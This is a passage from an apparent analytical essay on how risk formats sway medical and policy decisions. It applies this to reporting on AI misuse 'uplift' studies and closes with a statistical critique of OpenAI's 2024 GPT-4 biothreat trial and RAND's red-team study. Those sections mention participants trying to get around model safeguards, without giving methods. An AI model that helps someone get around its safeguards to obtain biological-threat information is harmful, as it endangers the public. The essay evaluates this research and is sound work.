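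*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* (Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld, 2013) found an even larger gap among family doctors in Sweden. At five lectures, Hagström asked the doctors to vote with keypads on whether they would take a drug themselves. When the drug would halve their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease over ten years, 68 percent said yes. Shortly afterwards, only 18 percent said they would take a drug to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98 to 99 percent, which is the same effect. For a second drug, 86 percent accepted a 33 percent reduction in risk, but only 16 percent accepted the equivalent improvement from 97 to 98 percent.

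These gaps overstate the influence of relative figures because the wording changed in two ways at once, from relative to absolute and from the risk of dying to the chance of staying well. The same two changes lowered agreement among the Geneva doctors by 42 percentage points, and 16 of those points came from the switch from deaths to survival. The Swedish doctors also all saw the two versions in the same order, so their first answer may have affected their second. The Geneva trial randomized the versions, so it is a better guide to the size of the effect.

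### Format against personal values

If people choose differently when the same risk is presented in different formats, that does not show which choice is better. Someone who dreads heart disease may sensibly take a drug that someone else finds too expensive. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) therefore measured what people cared about before telling them how well a drug worked.

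The researchers recruited 2,978 people online, mostly in North America and Norway. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that their doctor had offered them statins, a daily pill that would cost them $50 a month. They rated how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay for the pills and to take them. The researchers then gave each participant one of six descriptions of the same benefit, a 30 percent reduction in a ten-year risk of 6 percent. That lowers the risk to 4.2 percent, so about 56 people would have to take statins for ten years to prevent one case.

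Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74 percent chose statins. The other five groups saw the benefit in absolute terms, such as a difference, a number needed to treat or a count of people, and 51 to 56 percent of each group chose statins.

In every group, people who cared more about heart disease, and less about cost and inconvenience, were more likely to choose statins. But the relative format raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points whatever people cared about. The wording mattered about as much as a large difference in personal values. Using a statistical model, Carling and colleagues predicted that 66 percent of people at the lower quartile of concern would choose statins if they saw the relative figure, compared with 63 percent at the upper quartile if they saw an absolute figure.

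The participants were unusually well educated, and 63 percent had at least 17 years of schooling. The team stopped recruiting at about 500 people per group instead of the planned 750 or more, but the smaller sample hardly matters for a gap this large. When participants later saw all six versions, 31 percent preferred the counts of people and 30 percent preferred the relative reduction, so readers' preferences would not have settled which format to use.

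### Giving the baseline and the ratio separately

The obvious remedy is to report the baseline risk alongside the relative risk. *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* (Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2008) tested this in interviews with 1,519 Danes aged 40 and over. The interviewers described a drug that would reduce the risk of a heart attack by between 10 and 60 percent, chosen at random. They also told about half the respondents that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years.

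Among people who heard the low baseline, 56.9 percent accepted the drug, compared with 58.1 percent of those who did not hear it. The team had expected the low baseline to make the drug less attractive. With groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about four. The size of the benefit also made little difference. Acceptance was 49 percent for a reduction of 10 percent and around 60 percent for all the larger reductions. People who heard the baseline responded slightly more to the size of the reduction, but a direct test did not confirm that the baseline was the cause.

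This is not strong evidence against stating baselines. All the respondents heard that their risk was "slightly increased", which may have suggested a figure near 1 percent anyway. Those who heard the baseline also had to do the arithmetic themselves, which most people find difficult. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 28 percent of patients given both the baseline and the relative change correctly identified the absolute benefit.

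Giving both rates removes the need to multiply, but it does not prevent every mistake. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, asked 101 Brazilian dentists about an imaginary gum treatment. Without treatment, 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth. The number would fall to 3 with treatment and to 2 with treatment plus antibiotics. One group of dentists saw these counts, and the other saw a baseline of 4 percent and relative reductions of 25 and 50 percent. The researchers asked both groups how many patients in 100 would avoid losing teeth because of each treatment. The correct answers were 1 and 2.

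Only 31 percent of the dentists who saw counts got both answers right, compared with 25 percent of those who saw relative reductions, and this difference could easily be due to chance. The counts did prevent some of the worst errors. Of the dentists who saw them, 45 percent thought at least 20 patients in 100 would benefit, compared with 69 percent of those who saw relative reductions.

The two groups made different mistakes. Many dentists who saw relative reductions answered 25 and 50, as if the percentages applied to all patients. Many who saw counts answered 97 and 98, because they counted every patient who kept their teeth as helped by the treatment, although 96 would have kept them anyway. This may explain why the dentists who saw counts rated the treatment as more effective than the other group did, which is the opposite of Cochrane's finding. The two groups did not differ significantly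 in how strongly they recommended antibiotics.

A reader of an uplift result could make the same mistake. If 40 in 100 people complete a task with an AI model and 38 in 100 complete it without one, the model adds two successes per 100 people. A summary should state that difference as well as the two rates, so that readers don't credit the model with all 40.

### What news readers infer from a ratio

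Many readers never receive a baseline. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* reports that only 8 to 20 percent of published medical trials give both relative and absolute effects, although reporting guidelines recommend giving both. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues examined what readers do when the baseline is missing, using a real story on the BBC News website in March 2019.

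The story reported that people who ate more mushrooms were less likely to develop mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory or thinking. Some visitors read that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chances by 50 percent. Others read that about 9 in 100 people who ate that much received the diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one portion a week. The researchers analyzed answers from 1,093 readers to a survey linked at the end of the story.

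A group of 189 readers of the relative version guessed the two absolute risks. Their median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the true figures of 19 and 9. But 97 percent of the individual readers were wrong, with a median error of 11 percentage points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower one. Thirty of the 189 wrongly guessed that eating more mushrooms raised the risk. Readers of the absolute version only had to recall the figures, and their median error was zero for both.

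Readers who were given the absolute figures were unsurprisingly more accurate, since they only had to remember a number that the other group had to guess. The more useful finding is that the two groups rated the story as equally interesting and equally easy to understand, because journalists may worry that absolute figures make a story dull or hard to follow.

Readers of the relative version rated the story as harder to understand if they first had to guess the absolute risks. They apparently did not notice that these were missing until someone asked about them. The Danish survey supports this, since about a quarter of respondents had some difficulty understanding the size of the drug's effect whether or not they had heard the baseline. An official may therefore find a briefing clear but still lack the number needed to interpret it.

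Farmer, Freeman and colleagues attribute the accurate medians to the wisdom of crowds, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. This works only if the group has a roughly correct idea of the baseline. They doubt it would work for a rare disease with a baseline of 1 in 10,000, because people tend to overestimate small risks. A widespread misconception would push most guesses in the same direction, and a distressing subject might too. The study was also about a fall in risk, and people may react differently to a rise.

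All of these doubts apply to AI misuse. Few people have any experience that would help them guess how often attempts to make a biological weapon succeed, and the subject is frightening. Even if the median guess were accurate, it would not help much, because an official who reads a briefing alone has only their own guess.

### Newer reviews and the details of wording

The most thorough recent evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, an American project that reviewed experiments on health numbers with adults without medical training. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers 101 studies of how people respond to differences between probabilities. In 14 of 17 findings, relative figures led to stronger intentions to act than absolute figures did, and the reviewers rated this evidence as strong. The review probably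 includes some of the same experiments as Cochrane's, so the two are not fully independent.

Several of those findings come from adding a relative figure to other statistics. In one high-quality experiment, a treatment seemed more effective when a relative reduction accompanied the two absolute rates than when the rates appeared alone. This complicates the usual advice to report both kinds of figure. Readers who see both can at least check the ratio against the rates, and I.M. Matters reports that combined information led to the most accurate decisions in the Geneva trial. But a prominent "doubled" can still affect readers who also have the rates.

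People also react differently to different absolute formats. In two experiments, they worried less about side effects when they read the baseline followed by the increase, such as "10 in 100, plus 3 more", than when they read the two totals, 10 in 100 and 13 in 100. A difference also looks larger in a chart that shows only the people affected than in one that includes everyone else. An uplift report that charts only the participants who succeeded would probably seem more alarming than one that charts the failures too.

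Animation does not seem to solve these problems. In *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024) found 24 studies of moving or interactive graphics but no strong evidence that these worked better than still ones, and some made people perform worse.

The evidence on understanding is thinner than the evidence on persuasion. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) rated most of the evidence on understanding weak or insufficient. The main exception is the finding that people calculate more accurately with counts out of a fixed number, such as 5 in 100 and 25 in 100, than with percentages or with figures such as 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. But in one large study, people answered questions about differences better with percentages. Using the same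 denominator throughout probably matters more than choosing between "25 percent" and "25 in 100".

Relative figures may be better for comparing treatments. In some experiments, people were better at picking the more effective of several treatments when they saw relative reductions, although the evidence for this is weak. The result is plausible if the treatments share a baseline, because the ratios then rank them correctly. Ratios could likewise help an official rank AI models that researchers had tested against the same control group, but they would not show how dangerous any of the models was.

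### From medical choices to misuse

The experiments strongly suggest that relative figures usually make a medical benefit seem larger. The evidence that they also make an added harm seem larger is weaker, and the evidence covered here comes mainly from the Michigan survey. That survey found a large effect in the expected direction, but its baseline cancer risk was hypothetical and extremely low. Doubling a baseline risk of 20 percent would add 20 percentage points, so describing that risk as "double" would not exaggerate the harm.

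Almost all the choices were also hypothetical, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may decide differently when the treatment is real. The pill warning changed real behavior, but it offers no comparison between formats. Benda and colleagues reviewed studies of both intentions and behavior, but found few that tracked actual behavior.

A more serious problem for uplift studies is that nobody knows how often people without AI would succeed in causing a catastrophe, whereas the medical experiments presented the baseline risk as a known fact. An official who reads "from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100" might think the figures describe attacks rather than a laboratory exercise, and their precision could make that mistake more likely. Benda and colleagues found no studies in their Part 2 review that tested ways of showing uncertainty about a difference, so the medical evidence offers little help when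 the baseline is a guess.

The experiments also don't show that the smaller-looking figure always leads to the better decision. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues favor absolute risks in news stories, except for rare, severe harms that people can easily prevent. They give the example of wearing a seatbelt, where a relative figure may be more appropriate for persuading people. A cheap safeguard against AI misuse could be a similar case. But seatbelt wearers bear both the risk and the inconvenience themselves, while officials decide for other people, and none of the 35 studies in Cochrane's review involved policymakers.

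## Experiments with officials who decide on behalf of others

Fahey, Griffiths and Peters, a team in England, tried the same formats on health officials in *Evidence based purchasing* (1995). They wrote to 182 members of 13 health authorities, the boards that decided which services the National Health Service would buy for their areas. They asked how willing each member would be to fund mammography, which screens women for breast cancer, and a rehabilitation program for heart patients.

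### One result presented as four programs

The researchers described each result in four ways, as if it came from four different programs, though the descriptions were equivalent apart from rounding. In one version of the heart program, deaths fell by 20 percent; in another, by 3 percentage points; in the third, survival rose from 84 to 87 percent; and in the fourth, 31 people had to take part to prevent one death.

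Of the 182 members, 140 (77 percent) replied. For both programs, they gave significantly higher scores to the relative reduction than to the other three versions. The gap was larger for mammography, where the outcome is rarer. Few women die of breast cancer during a screening trial, so cutting those deaths by a third may lower a woman's risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Only three members realized that all four versions described the same result, and none of the three claimed any training in epidemiology.

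Members who thought they were comparing four real programs had a reason to look for differences, which may have exaggerated the gaps. They also answered by post, without a budget to balance or colleagues to argue with. But they saw all four versions together, which gave them a better chance of noticing the trick than an official who reads a single briefing.

The survey was 12 years old when Cochrane's search ended, so its date doesn't explain why the review counted no policymakers. Either the reviewers left it out for another reason, or they did not class the board members as policymakers.

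### Percentages and percentage points in local government

A much larger experiment in November 2025 found a similar preference among American local officials. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed pairs of imaginary programs on housing, crime or staff burnout to 1,713 city and county employees and asked which program, if either, they would recommend. A table listed 15 facts about each program, such as its cost, its effect and how researchers had evaluated it. The team varied these facts at random.

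In the housing version, employees first read that 6 percent of the city's low-income renters faced eviction, and that the standard deviation across similar cities was 3 percentage points. A large effect was half a standard deviation, or 1.5 percentage points, which equals a 25 percent reduction in evictions.

Employees were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than when they saw it in percentage points or standard deviations. For comparison, a large effect in any wording raised recommendations by 28 percentage points over no effect. The employees had all seen the baseline on an earlier screen, but they would have had to convert the figures themselves.

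The quality of the evidence had little effect on employees' recommendations. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a program tested in a randomized experiment than one supported by focus groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points, and a statistically significant result added 4.2 points over an insignificant one. Employees also rated programs with large effects as better researched, although the researchers had assigned effects and methods independently. An official who reads that a model "tripled" success may therefore give a ten-person pilot as much credit as a large trial.

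Spohn and colleagues found no systematic differences between shorter and longer tables in pilots, which suggests that people did not skim because of the tables' length. The response rate is a bigger concern, since only 0.7 percent of the people they emailed took part. Only 2.5 percent of the participants held elected office.

### A thousand times the impact for ten times the price

An official who understands an effect still has to decide how much it matters. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested how 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies made this judgment. The participants were 13 percent of those invited. Most held senior positions, and all worked with evidence about programs.

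Each employee read about six imaginary programs and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one, from less than $1,000 to $1 billion. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted and whether the measured outcome was the final goal or a step toward it. Toma and Bell combined these into a single measure of impact, the number of people helped multiplied by the years of benefit. They varied it so that the best version of a program had up to 1,000 times the impact of the worst.

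They report the results as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in the value officials placed on a program for each 1 percent change in its impact. The elasticity would be 1 if officials valued programs in proportion to their impact, but it was 0.33. Doubling a program's impact therefore raised its value by about 26 percent (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26), and multiplying its impact by 1,000 raised its value only about tenfold.

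The Office of Evaluation Sciences, the federal office that ran the survey, gives a slightly different figure in *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, where doubling impact raises value by 33 percent. That figure comes from applying the elasticity directly to a 100 percent change, a method that is accurate only for small changes.

Officials were most sensitive to how long the effects lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58, compared with 0.24 for the number of people reached and 0.23 for the type of outcome. The last figure matters for uplift studies, which nearly always measure a proxy outcome. For example, one program might get people to click on an advertisement for a health group, while another gets them to join. The descriptions stated how many clicks led to one new member. If 1 click in 100 led to a new member, an elasticity of 0.23 implies that officials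 would value the first program at about a third of a program that gained the same number of members, when a proportional valuation would be a hundredth. An official who makes the same mistake with an uplift study would treat a feasible written protocol as much closer to an attack than it is.

Low sensitivity isn't necessarily an error. An official might get credit for launching a program however many people it helps, or might have good reasons to care about who benefits. The experiments also tested programs that help people, so the results may not apply to risks. If they did, an official would be only about ten times as worried by a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe as by a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

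### "A fair chance"

Officials often receive no number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent, but their written report to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *Value of precision*, the report's author, General David Gray, said the Chiefs had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable.

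Intelligence agencies have long defended expressing probabilities in words, arguing that a number makes a guess look more scientific than it is. If so, numbers should make officials more willing to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 students at two American military colleges, most of them lieutenant colonels, colonels or naval officers of equal rank.

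The officers read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. One randomly chosen group read probabilities in words (the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site) and the other read them as percentages (the chance was 65 percent). The officers then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information.

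At one college, 199 officers read only the hostage scenario, with middling odds. Average support for the rescue was 5.33 among those given the odds in words and 4.52 among those given numbers. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. At the other college, 208 officers read three scenarios with good, middling or poor odds. Numbers lowered their support by 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance, but by 0.92 points for the same hostage scenario.

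Numbers therefore did not make officers more eager to act, and sometimes made them more cautious. This may be mostly due to the specific number used, rather than to precision in general. If officers normally take "likely" to mean 75 or 80 percent, those who read "65 percent" learned that the odds were worse than they would have assumed. That would still be a good reason to give officials the number.

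A second experiment tested how officers estimate probabilities. They answered questions about foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and said how sure they were. Those who had to use percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, particularly if they were already poor at the task. One explanation the researchers had proposed is that someone who is nearly sure writes 95 percent, while "very likely" can mean as little as 80 percent. Numbers in a briefing may therefore help the minister who reads it more than the analyst who writes it.

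### Lives saved, lives lost and the voters watching

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested whether wording affects politicians' choices by giving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel a well-known problem about a disease. In its standard form, the disease threatens to kill 600 people. Some participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Others choose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The two pairs of options are identical except for their wording.

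Of the 154 politicians who completed the task, an estimated 41 percent gambled when they read about gains and 80 percent when they read about losses, according to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. This very large effect concerns the difference between describing lives saved and lives lost, not between ratios and absolute risks. Writers of a report on AI misuse could face the same choice of wording, for example when they describe a safeguard by the attacks it would stop or by those that would still get through.

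Sheffer and colleagues also tested whether accountability makes politicians more careful. In the disease problem, 54 percent of those whose version stressed accountability took the gamble, compared with 60 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and it went in opposite directions in Belgium and Canada.

In another task, 382 politicians decided whether to put $100 million more into a disappointing $500 million loan program. Some also read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. Support for the program was 81 percent in this group and 86 percent among the rest, again not a significant difference. Reading about reporters is probably weaker pressure than facing them, so real scrutiny could still matter, but these results give no reason to expect that it would.

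### Evidence that clashes with an official's views

Officials can misread a result for reasons unrelated to its wording. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39 percent of the country's total. They first asked whether the councillors preferred public or private provision of services. Later they showed some of them a table of parents' opinions of two imaginary schools and asked which school performed better.

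At one school, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were dissatisfied. At the other, 47 were satisfied and 9 were dissatisfied. The second school did better, with 84 percent of parents satisfied compared with 77 percent at the first, but a hasty reader may notice only that 107 is more than 47. A second group of councillors answered a similar question about road maintenance.

When the providers had neutral names such as "School A", 73 to 77 percent of councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. About a quarter therefore got a simple comparison wrong without any political motive.

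The councillors' answers changed when the table labeled one provider as public and the other as private. An estimated 84 to 98 percent of councillors whose views the correct answer most strongly supported got it right, compared with 38 to 61 percent of those whose views it most strongly contradicted. The effect of prior views was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

More evidence did not stop councillors' prior views from affecting their answers. In a further experiment, councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after surgery, using results for one, three or five types of injury that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider was better, prior views affected the answers more with results for five types of injury than with results for one. When the public provider was better, the number of results made no clear difference.

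AI regulation also divides politicians, so their existing views could affect how they read a table of uplift results. Someone who already thinks the danger is exaggerated might look only at the raw counts. A clearer format would help with honest mistakes, but it might do much less for a reader who wants a particular answer.

Officials do place some value on evidence, though. Columbia Business School's *Power of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which 900 officials from 657 Brazilian municipalities were willing to pay about $36 on average to learn the results of a study of an early childhood program.

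### Are officials better at this than the public?

Several of these teams also gave the same tasks to ordinary citizens. In the table, a smaller effect of wording is better, while a larger response to impact is better because it is closer to proportional.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma and Bell | Rise in a program's value when its impact is 1,000 times as large | about 10 times | about 4 times |
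| Friedman and colleagues | Change in support when numbers replace words, all scenarios | −0.10 points | −0.45 points |
| Friedman and colleagues | The same, for the hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.92 and −0.81 points | −0.98 points |
| Sheffer and colleagues | Extra share who gamble when they read about losses | 39 percentage points | 35 percentage points |

The federal employees did better than the public, though both groups were far from proportional. The politicians did no better than the citizens, and the Danish councillors let their views influence their reading about as much as other Danes did. The military officers are harder to judge, because the wording affected them less than it affected the public across all the scenarios combined, but about as much in the hostage scenario.

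Officials' sensitivity to impact may depend on the kind of experience they have. Toma and Bell found that officials with more experience of the sort of decision in the survey were more sensitive to impact. But the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that experience with evaluation was not associated with greater sensitivity. If that pattern holds for AI, someone who has worked on biological security might interpret an uplift result better than someone who is only used to reading studies, though few governments have many people with biological security experience to spare.

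### What staff and training could add

Officials usually have staff who can check the arithmetic and find the baseline, but none of these experiments included a human adviser. The closest equivalent is a pair of aids that Toma and Bell tested on the same federal employees.

One aid was a calculator that converted each possible budget into a yearly cost per person helped. It used only facts already on the page, but it raised the elasticity by 0.20, from 0.33 to 0.53. The other aid showed two versions of a program side by side and raised the elasticity by 0.26. With these aids, 1,000 times the impact would multiply a program's value by roughly 40 to 60, instead of 10. Preferences alone can't explain this change, so part of the original insensitivity must have come from the difficulty of the task. The side-by-side version may overstate the effect a little, because two programs that differ in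 one number make it obvious which number the researchers care about.

For an uplift study, an adviser could convert a ratio into the number of extra successes among a stated number of attempts and compare the new model with an older one. Neither task takes much work if the adviser has the baseline.

Training is another option. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty. Politicians may be harder to help, since *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2024) found them more resistant than the general public to attempts to reduce bias. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a short lesson can correct overconfidence in someone who has no stake in the answer.

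None of these experiments used findings about AI. The military scenarios come closest because they involved deadly risks and uncertain intelligence, but the hostage scenario put the chance of finding the hostages at 50 to 80 percent. Estimates of the chance of catastrophic misuse are usually far lower and much less certain. The local government experiment compared the relevant formats, but its topics were evictions and youth crime.

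A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign officials to see the result of the same uplift trial as a ratio, a difference or two counts, then ask what safeguards they would require before a company released the model. Getting enough officials to answer may be the hardest part, but it is possible, since the military colleges that handed out Friedman and colleagues' surveys got replies from more than 95 percent of their students.

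## OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 trial: a small effect that was not statistically significant

On January 31, 2024, OpenAI published a trial testing whether GPT-4 helped people find the information needed to create a biological threat. Different readers soon described its data as showing no effect, a slight effect or a fourfold increase.

### Experts, students and two versions of the model

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

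Each participant answered five written research tasks, which covered the stages of an attack from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and completeness (whether it included the supporting detail). OpenAI also measured innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks.

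The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the standard version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The model did not save time or make the tasks seem easier, and scores for innovation were low with or without it. OpenAI suspected that completeness scores rose partly because the model writes long answers, while people using the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

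The experts used a research version of GPT-4 and the students did not, which may explain why the model appears in the table to have helped experts more. A simple search of the chat logs found refusals in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the experts'. Students might have gained more with the research version.

OpenAI's summary was that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The trial could not establish that upper limit. The 0.88 gain for experts was a central estimate, so the true gain could have been larger, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. A later sentence in the same article was more accurate, saying that access to the research version "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

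### One test or fifty

OpenAI's finding that the effect was not significant depended on how many comparisons it counted. It compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. If the model had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by luck.

OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

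Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought this footnote undermined the whole conclusion. He argued that the correction suits researchers who test many things without a clear hypothesis, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. For total accuracy, this is a good argument. The correction is also stricter than necessary when scores tend to rise and fall together, as they probably did here. It also makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm.

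But a single uncorrected test is only safe if the researchers choose it before they see the data. OpenAI listed five measures without naming one as the main outcome. Picking total accuracy afterwards because it was significant would bring back the risk of a false positive that the correction is meant to reduce. The larger trial Marcus proposes, with experts and a single test registered in advance, would settle the matter.

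### Four experts against one

An average gain doesn't show how many people reached a dangerous level. If 25 people gain an average of 0.88 points on a single task, each may have gained nearly one point, or four or five people may have gained five points each and the rest almost nothing. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task.

On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached this cut-off, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus wrote that one could read this as experts being "four times more likely to succeed", and found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the media had mentioned it.

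The ratio is indeed 4, and the difference is 12 percentage points (16 percent minus 4 percent). To see how easily luck could produce this, suppose that GPT-4 made no difference and that the same five experts would have passed in either group. The chance that random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group is

[C(25,4) × C(25,1) + C(25,5)] / C(50,5) = 369,380 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.17

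where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test. A gap this large in the model's favor would therefore arise by chance about one time in six. OpenAI used a related method, Barnard's exact test, and found no significant difference on any task.

The approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.5 to 33 for the ratio of the pass rates and from −4 to 28 percentage points for the difference. The data are compatible with GPT-4 halving the pass rate or raising it thirtyfold. Reporting "no effect" would be wrong because an increase is still the better guess, and the trial could not rule out a large one. Saying that GPT-4 "quadrupled" the pass rate would also be wrong, because it presents a very uncertain estimate as a finding.

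So few participants reached the cut-off that one person can change the headline result. The table shows what the result would have been if a different number of experts in the control group had reached the cut-off.

| Controls who passed, out of 25 | GPT-4 users who passed, out of 25 | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) | One-sided exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | infinite | 16 | 0.055 |
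| 1 (actual result) | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.33 |

Even if no one in the control group had passed, the result would have narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. If GPT-4 really raised the pass rate from 4 to 16 percent, a trial would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

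This figure is still weak evidence despite Marcus's argument against the correction. Formulation was one of ten comparisons at that cut-off, five for experts and five for students, and a striking ratio is much more likely to turn up among ten comparisons than in one chosen beforehand. Marcus also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison assumes the five results are independent, but the same 50 experts did every task. If the abler experts happened to land in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on all five.

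### Where to put the cut-off

In principle, only a score of 10 meant that a participant had described a step successfully. OpenAI set the cut-off at 8 because it considered scores close to 10 worrying too. It also tried other cut-offs, but very few people scored 9 or 10 except on the first task, so those two showed little. At 7, as at 8, more experts passed with GPT-4 than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

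The choice of 8 therefore did not create or hide the overall pattern. But any cut-off loses information, because it ignores a rise from 3 to 7 while counting a rise from 7 to 8 as a success. The grading lost more. As Walsh (2024) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, so someone with one gap could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

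Marcus also objected that nobody knows how a score in the experiment relates to danger in the real world. OpenAI largely agreed and called for more research on how much increased access to information would be dangerous.

### RAND's teams and the models that refused

Six days before OpenAI's article, the research organization RAND had released a more reassuring study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The study asked teams of three to play malicious groups and write plans for an attack. The 12 main teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model called A, and one had the internet and a model called B.

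Eight experts rated the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale. The researchers multiplied the two ratings and took the square root to get a viability score, so that strength in one area could not fully make up for weakness in the other. The average score was 3.52 for internet-only teams and 3.30 for teams with a model, a difference of −0.22 that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

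The 95 percent interval for that difference, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from about −1.2 to 0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they could detect only differences of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The makeup of the teams seemed to matter more than the models. An extra team with experience in getting around safeguards had the highest score, 5.24, but judging by its chat logs, its biology score came from careful reading of scientific papers. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, even though they could use a model.

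In RAND's study, Model A rejected many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet. Model B was more willing to help, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The study therefore tested what people could get from models with their safeguards in place, while the experts in OpenAI's trial used a model that did not refuse requests. This may partly explain why OpenAI saw a gain and RAND did not, though the tasks, scoring and sample sizes also differed.

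RAND also found that none of the 15 plans was good enough to carry out an effective attack. Because the internet-only plans failed too, this result shows that the task was hard, and officials can't take it as reassurance that the models added little.

The report also contains an error that shows how easy it is to get very small percentages wrong. Mouton and colleagues wrote that 36 of 209,706 recorded terrorist attacks used a biological weapon, and gave this as 0.0001 percent. The correct figure is 0.017 percent, or about 1 in 5,800. They apparently mistook the proportion, 0.00017, for a percentage.

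### From "not significant" to "no uplift"

Near the end of their report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's shorter summaries were less carefully worded and presented a finding about the scores of 12 written plans as a statement about the risk of attacks. The abstract stated that using the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a RAND newsletter for "policy people", stated that existing models were "not capable of helping to facilitate" one. Walsh quotes the press release as stating that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack".

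OpenAI's result changed in similar ways as others reported it. Semafor's headline described GPT-4 as making it only "slightly easier" to create a bioweapon, close to OpenAI's own wording. The newsletter item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called the model "no more risky than online search". The title of a forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, went further, although the post noted that the trial was too small to detect small effects.

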